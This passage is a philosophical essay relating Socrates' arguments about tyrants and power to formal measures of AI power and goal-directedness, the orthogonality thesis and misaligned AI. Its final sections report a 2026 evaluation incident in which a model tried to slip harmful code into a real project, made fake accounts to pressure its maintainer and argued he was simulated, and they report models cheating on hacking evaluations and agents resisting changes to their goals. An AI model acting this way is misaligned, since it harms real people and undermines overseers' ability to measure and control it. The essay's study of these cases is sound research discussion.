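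POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward for the state itself. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

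Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its cell has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it can choose between staying in its cell and moving permanently to one other room, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it could choose any of nine places to stay in permanently, its POWER would be 0.9.

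These figures depend on the distribution of goals being averaged. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be in the dead-end state, that state has the *greatest* possible POWER. Their main results therefore concern most reward functions. They prove that in many environments where someone could shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open.

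*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises this conception as the ability to achieve "valuable states" in the future. "Valuable" here means only that a state scores highly on some reward function.

POWER belongs to a position, whoever occupies it. If the just Aristides replaced Archelaus on the throne of Macedon and had the same options, his POWER would be the same, because the average does not depend on what either man actually wants. A fool on the throne would have as much POWER as a clever man, since the definition assumes that the agent acts as well as possible. Polus judged tyrants in much the same way, admiring the range of things a tyrant could do without asking whether a particular tyrant knew how to use it.

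In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards from state to state, and lets them have any preferences about final outcomes. He shows that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. Russell had met the same difficulty in his example of the two artists. The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals. Polus' tyrant, who manages everything in the city at his own discretion, roughly approximates such an agent.

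Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply a similar idea to people. They want AI systems to increase people's power, so they need a measure of it that a system can calculate. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability that he would reach it if he tried. It raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, adds the results, and takes the logarithm to base 2. A person who is sure to reach whichever of *k* goals he chooses has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a sure choice between two goals gives 1 bit.

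The exponent gives more weight to goals that a person can reach reliably. If it is 2, a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, has four goals that he can reach with probability 1/2. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so he has zero bits of power. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Heitzig and Potham also allow for people's habits, limited information and mistakes.

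They deliberately prevent the system from guessing what people actually want, because preferences change and are hard to identify. They believe the ability to pursue diverse goals is essential to wellbeing, so they think this kind of power is usually good for people. That belief is their reason for measuring power, but it isn't part of the measurement. By their measure, even the man without sense in the *Euthydemus*, who is better off doing less, would gain bits of power with every new option.

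### Where the ranking comes from

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully AI models use their abilities toward a given goal, such as building a tower of blocks. It compares each model's performance with the performance its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1, because it made full use of the abilities it had. The experimenters choose the task, and the score doesn't depend on whether anybody needs a tower.

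All these measures depend on something that the person doing the measuring must supply.

| Measure | Goal or ranking supplied | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (*Measuring Optimization Power*) | The agent's preferences | How likely each outcome is by default |
| Universal intelligence (*Universal Intelligence*) | The rewards in every environment | A weight for each environment |
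| POWER (Turner and colleagues) | A spread of reward functions | How much later rewards count |
| Human power in bits (Heitzig and Potham) | A set of possible goals | A model of how people behave |
| Goal-directedness (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*) | The assigned task | An estimate of the agent's abilities |

One can calculate any of these numbers without knowing whether the goals are good. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes researchers who train a powerful agent to improve the world by human values, but the agent ends up with its own value function, *g*. A separate number, *k*, represents its optimizing power. When *k* is zero, the agent leaves the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. As *k* grows, the expected value of the outcome, measured by *g*, never falls and approaches the highest value possible. Changing *k* does not change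 *g*, so making the agent more powerful does not correct its values.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Yudkowsky wanted to measure optimization power so that he could make predictions. If he thinks that someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something about its preferences, he expects it to steer events towards outcomes that it ranks highly, even if he doesn't know how it will do so. Someone at the Macedonian court who knew how badly Archelaus wanted the throne, and how capable he was, could have predicted that Perdiccas' legitimate son would never be king, but not that Archelaus would drown the boy in a well and tell his mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose.

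For this purpose, the ranking has to be the agent's own, whether or not it is correct. Someone who knew that murder was bad for Archelaus, and therefore predicted that he would spare the boy, would have been wrong. Alcetas presumably made a similar mistake when he accepted an invitation from Archelaus, his nephew, who then murdered him.

An observer usually has to infer the ranking from what the agent does, and with enough ingenuity he can find one to fit anything. If thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, he could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's test is whether talk of goals shortens the description of what happens. Such talk doesn't shorten the description of a coin that always lands heads, since "the coin always lands heads" is already shorter than any account of what the coin wants. It does shorten the description of a skilled person whose individual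 steps are hard to foresee but who keeps arriving at the same kind of result. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

An agent may also behave well for reasons of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence that they have the goals their makers intended, because a system with different goals may find it useful to be helpful. An observer who had seen only how Archelaus welcomed Alcetas would have thought that Archelaus ranked Alcetas' return to the throne near the top of his preferences. The more capable the observer thought Archelaus was, the more confidently he would have predicted that Alcetas would return to the throne.

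## Would scoring power by the true good exclude misaligned AI?

The formula for optimization power needs a ranking of outcomes, but the ranking doesn't have to be the agent's own. A follower of Socrates could apply the formula to a ranking of outcomes by how good they really are. This gives *good-ranked optimization power*, the closest measure in bits to what Socrates meant by power. A misaligned agent is an artificial agent that effectively pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Good-ranked optimization power seems to offer a quick way to deny that such an agent has any significant power.

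*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) mentions an artificial agent whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose its makers meant it to manage the island's harbour, but it pursues only the count. People disturb the sand, so it drives them off the island. Before it acted, there were 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and it has brought about the one it ranks first.

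### Rescoring the example

The sand counter scores 10 bits on its own ranking, the highest score possible. If the 1,024 outcomes are ranked by true goodness instead, its score depends on where its favourite outcome falls in that ranking.

| Place of its favourite outcome by true goodness | Share of outcomes at least as good | Good-ranked optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
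| 32nd | 32/1,024 | 5 bits |
| 512th | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| 768th | 768/1,024 | about 0.4 bits |
| 1,024th | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |

An outcome drawn at random scores about 1.44 bits on average, whatever the ranking. If the empty island ranks 768th, the sand counter scores below that average. If it ranks last, the score is 0, the lowest possible. Socrates said that tyrants have the *least* power, and on this scale that is true of any agent that gets its favourite outcome when that outcome is the worst one.

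The scale also fits Socrates' view of skill. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. Suppose the empty island is the worst outcome of all, and that chance decides what happens whenever the sand counter fails to bring it about. If the sand counter succeeds half the time, it averages 5.72 bits on its own ranking and 0.72 bits on the true one. If it succeeds nine times in ten, it averages 9.14 and 0.14. The more skilled it becomes, the lower it scores on the true ranking, much as a tyrant's freedom to do as he sees fit makes it easier for him to do what he does not want.

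But the outcome for a stone on the beach is left to chance, so the stone averages 1.44 bits and comes out more powerful than the sand counter. A low score can therefore hide great ability. A pupil who gets a hundred true-or-false questions all wrong almost certainly knows the answers, like the expert in the *Hippias Minor* who lies about arithmetic, because guessing would get about half of them right. An agent that reliably brings about the worst of 1,024 outcomes hits as small a target as one that reliably brings about the best.

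We could subtract the chance average, so that the stone scores 0 and the sand counter scores −1.44. A negative score would indicate an ability to make things worse, which is still an ability, as Pike insisted in the dispute over whether God can sin.

The scale is also least informative about the outcomes that people most need warning about. Outcomes in the worse half, from 513th to last, all score between 0 and 1 bit. The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so the last one gets the same score whether it is slightly worse than the one before it or a catastrophe. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring how much better each outcome is than the worst one. This fails because adding an imaginary outcome that is far worse and has no chance of happening can make the scores as low as one likes.

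Ranking outcomes by the good has the advantage that the ranking is fixed, so two agents who bring about the same outcome get the same score, whatever their tastes. This addresses a worry from a reader of the same review, who hesitated to say that someone perfectly happy watching television at home has a lot of optimization power, even though he gets exactly what he likes best. But nobody can work out the score without knowing how good the outcomes are, and Socrates says he lacks that kind of knowledge.

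### Whose good

Ranking outcomes by true goodness requires saying whom they are good for. Socrates tells Polus that people kill and banish because they think it is better *for them*, so following him would mean ranking outcomes by how good they are for the sand counter.

Many people think it is good for someone to get what he wants. If this holds for machines too, the empty island is the best outcome for the sand counter. The sand counter therefore has 10 bits of good-ranked power, even though the islanders have lost their homes. Socrates could deny this only by arguing, as he did about Archelaus, that injustice harms whoever commits it.

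Socrates' argument about order in the soul is hard to apply to machines, even though it starts from things that craftsmen make, such as houses and ships. The sand counter lacks the order its makers meant to give it, but that doesn't show that the disorder is bad for the sand counter. When a badly built ship sinks, it is bad for the people aboard, but we don't think it is bad for the ship. And if a machine's proper order is whatever its makers intended, then a machine that a tyrant builds to hunt down his enemies is properly ordered when it finds them.

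Perhaps nothing is good or bad for the sand counter, because it feels nothing and has no interests. It would then have no Socratic power, but neither would the harbour manager its makers hoped for. The measure would exclude all machines, including aligned ones.

Ranking the outcomes by *everyone's* good avoids these difficulties and gives the sand counter a low score, as it should. But Socrates' claim was that tyrants fail to get what they themselves want. That claim astonished Polus, who never doubted that Archelaus was bad for other people.

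This ranking also would not separate misaligned machines from the rest. For example, the tyrant's machine might work as he intended, while a second machine built for the same purpose might warn his enemies instead.

| Machine | Does it do what its makers intended? | Power ranked by everyone's good |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour manager that runs the harbour well | Yes | High |
| Sand counter | No | Low |
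| Machine that finds the tyrant's enemies | Yes | Low |
| Machine that warns them instead | No | High |

Harmful machines get the low scores, whether or not they are misaligned. The machine that warns the enemies need not have good motives, since it might have an odd goal, such as keeping the roads busy, that happens to save lives.

### Whether the sand counter wants the good

To say that the sand counter lacks power in Socrates' own sense, we must show that it doesn't do what it wants. If its goals are perfectly consistent, like those of the coherent Caligula, the theories of wanting that scholars find in Plato give different answers about whether it does.

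Barney thinks that whenever people desire something, they are trying to get something really good. The sand counter may also be trying to do something worthwhile and be mistaken about sand, or its program may contain only a number to maximize. Bostrom allows for systems so alien that they contain nothing that clearly works like a belief or a desire, and suggests calling such a system an "optimization process". A system like that isn't trying to get anything good, so we can't say it has failed to get what it was after. Santas' theory has the same problem, since it requires the sand counter's intended object to be something good.

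Penner's argument starts from parents, who want what is really best for their children, not just what they think is best. It is persuasive because we already know that people care how their children's lives and their own go. We do not know this about the sand counter. Bostrom argues that almost any capable agent has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on survival in itself, because it can do more for its goal if it survives. The sand counter may therefore look after itself very carefully, but only so that it can keep counting. Penner's argument requires an agent that counts sand for the sake of its own good.

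On Segvic's theory, wanting something requires recognising that it is good, so the sand counter may want nothing at all. Then it has no Socratic power, but it isn't frustrated either. Kamtekar's test is whether getting a thing satisfies the one who sought it. If the sand counter finished and immediately began again, that might be a sign of some deeper want, or the sand counter might only be checking its total.

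Chafets held that a person wants to do something *provided that it is good*. Engineers might be very glad to build a machine that pursued its goal only on that condition. The sand counter is a problem because its goal has no such condition.

Brown and Shaw would question whether misaligned AI is excluded. They think we can tell what people want by asking whether their own beliefs and desires would lead them to change their minds. Socrates can use this test on Polus, who admires tyrants but also thinks injustice is shameful. The sand counter has only one goal and no shame, so Socrates would have no conflicting belief or desire to appeal to. On this theory, the sand counter apparently does what it wants. We could avoid that result by adding that one can only want what is really good, but that is what we were trying to establish.

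None of these theories gives a good reason to think that the sand counter secretly wants something better than sand. They were plausible about Archelaus because he was human, with a life that could go well or badly and attitudes much like other people's. An AI model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may resemble him more than the sand counter does, and it can at least answer Socrates' questions.

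### Dropping the word

Saying that the sand counter has no power may change only how we describe it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described this kind of move in his 1938 article *Persuasive Definitions*. A speaker gives a familiar word a new meaning but keeps its emotional force, in order to redirect people's feelings towards something else. In Stevenson's example, people admire "culture", meaning wide reading and knowledge of the arts, until someone tells them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. That person has discovered nothing about culture, but wants them to admire imaginative sensitivity instead.

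Socrates' claim about tyrants can work in the same way, though Polus had at least admitted that power is good for its possessor. People who discuss dangerous machines have not admitted this, and they use "powerful" mostly as a warning. If they hear that the sand counter is powerless, they may relax, which would leave the islanders worse off.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do not, the dispute was only about the word.

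Suppose an engineer says the sand counter is powerful, a Socratic philosopher says it is not, and both agree to stop using the word "power". They still agree that it can bring about nearly any outcome it ranks highly, that nobody on the island could stop it, and that the result is terrible. The engineer can give the same warning without the word, and if the philosopher meant only that the result is bad, the two no longer disagree.

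But the philosopher may also think that the sand counter wants something other than what it is doing. He and the engineer can give up the word "want" as well, and each predict what the sand counter would do if it understood itself and the world better. The philosopher might predict that it would stop counting and let the people come home, while the engineer might predict that it would only count faster. This is a real disagreement, and it matters because if the philosopher is right, more capable machines will tend to correct their own goals.

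### Intelligence and reason

Bostrom disagrees with this philosopher. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality or reason because some philosophers count a person as rational only if his goals make sense. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational not to care about one's suffering on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on that. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and someone who doesn't care about future Tuesdays might be excellent at all of these. Bostrom adds that a system could fail to meet important standards of rationality and be "nevertheless very powerful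 and able to exert strong influence on the world".

Bostrom evidently uses "powerful" as Polus did, but without the praise. Socrates denied that orators have the understanding he called *nous*. Bostrom could agree that the sand-counting AI also lacks *nous* and still warn people about that AI. He prefers the thinner notion because he wants to predict what such systems would do.

The orthogonality thesis does not rule out moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom replies that an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. In response, *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, many of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals disappear. The objection is strongest if the most capable planners cannot help grasping such truths. A machine that must predict how people will react to losing their homes will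 have to learn much about what they think is wrong. But it could learn this without coming to agree with them, just as Archelaus knew enough about hospitality to get his uncle to accept an invitation, and then killed him.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the orthogonality thesis is used. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both claims are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need *general* intelligence, like a human being's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

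Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It can supposedly think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning, but it cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would have this limit. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

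This is a fair challenge to anyone who imagines a brilliant machine that cannot consider whether its goal is worth pursuing. But a machine could consider that question without acting on the answer. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another one. A general gives up a battle because he cares more about the war. If the improved AlphaGo cares about nothing but Go, it can consider the thought that other things matter more, but it has no other concern that would lead it to agree. Bostrom adds that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. A clever sand counter might therefore refuse to talk to Socrates, as Callicles eventually does.

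Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. A machine might see what is right and have no motive to do it, but they say this is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. They doubt that there is yet a sound argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if people design or use it badly. So here, too, the danger doesn't depend on which word we use. The islanders have to leave whether we call the sand counter intelligent or only instrumentally intelligent.

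### A model that gave the right answer

A recent case shows how far a model's conduct can differ from its answers about right and wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model instead tried to get harmful code into a real software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm.

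The institute's researchers later recreated the situation without an internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the code, and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly what it was doing.

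After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in every trial, even with all sixteen additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the six other models they compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

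This may not refute Socrates, even though the model seems to know that the attack is bad and carries it out anyway. The model said that the attack would harm someone else, whereas Socrates holds that nobody willingly does what he knows is bad for himself. The researchers also asked their question in separate trials, and a model that answers correctly in one trial need not be making the same judgment while it attacks in another. Finally, all the models that attacked did so in many trials without considering real harm in their written reasoning. The share of attacks in which they did consider it ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

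When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often argued that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, and that nobody can be sure a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

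In one experiment, the researchers questioned the model after every step. As the work went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions run away unless they are tied down. He could say that the model had only a true opinion of this kind about the attack, and that someone with knowledge would have stopped.

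He might be right, but this defence is weak if the only evidence that the model lacked knowledge is that it attacked. It also makes knowledge of the good very hard to test for, because an examiner cannot find out whether a model can be trusted just by asking it what is right. This is also a problem for Brown and Shaw's method. Polus' admissions under questioning may reveal what he wanted all along, but it is much less clear that Mythos 5's answers reveal what it wants when nobody is questioning it.

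The experiment also bears on Müller and Cannon's challenge. The model could clearly produce the thought that an attack would hurt someone, but this ability did not stop the attack. This does not prove that moral insight can exist without moral motivation, because the model may have produced the right words without having any insight.

### Getting what one specified

Socrates' distinction between doing what seems best and doing what one wants is more useful when applied to the people who give machines their instructions. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if a machine works too fast for anyone to intervene, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

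Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him. In W. W. Jacobs' story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in the machinery at work. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules while destroying the country.

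Like the merchant whose ship sank, the factory owner did what seemed best to him, but not what he wanted. The difference is that nothing interfered with the owner's plan, and the machine did exactly what he told it to. It scores very high on the ranking in its instructions but close to the bottom on the owner's own ranking of outcomes, and a more efficient factory would have ruined him sooner.

This use of the distinction avoids most of the problems with scoring power by the true good. Nobody has to know the true good or decide whether a machine has a good of its own. Nor do we have to suppose that the owner secretly wants something he would deny wanting, since he can look at the warehouse and say that this is not what he was after. The argument needs only the weak conclusion of 468e, that a man can do as he sees fit without doing what he wants. But because it judges the result by the owner's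 own aims, it offers no protection against owners whose aims are bad. If a tyrant had a machine that understood him perfectly, Socrates would still say that the tyrant did not get what he wanted, but the tyrant's victims would be no safer.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had this problem in its own tests. It sets models hacking challenges to find out what they can do, and treats success as a sign of ability. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by July 2026 the institute had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats may produce the required result, but the institute does not learn what it wanted to know about the model's ability.

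The attack on the software project was a worse failure of the same kind, although not purely one of literal-mindedness, since the model also exceeded the limits of its task. The institute wanted to measure a skill safely on a simulated network, but at the time it routinely left internet access on during these tests, which it has since stopped doing. In nine of the 43 runs that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Wiener had feared that we might not know when to turn such a machine off until it was too late. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team learned something was wrong on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems.
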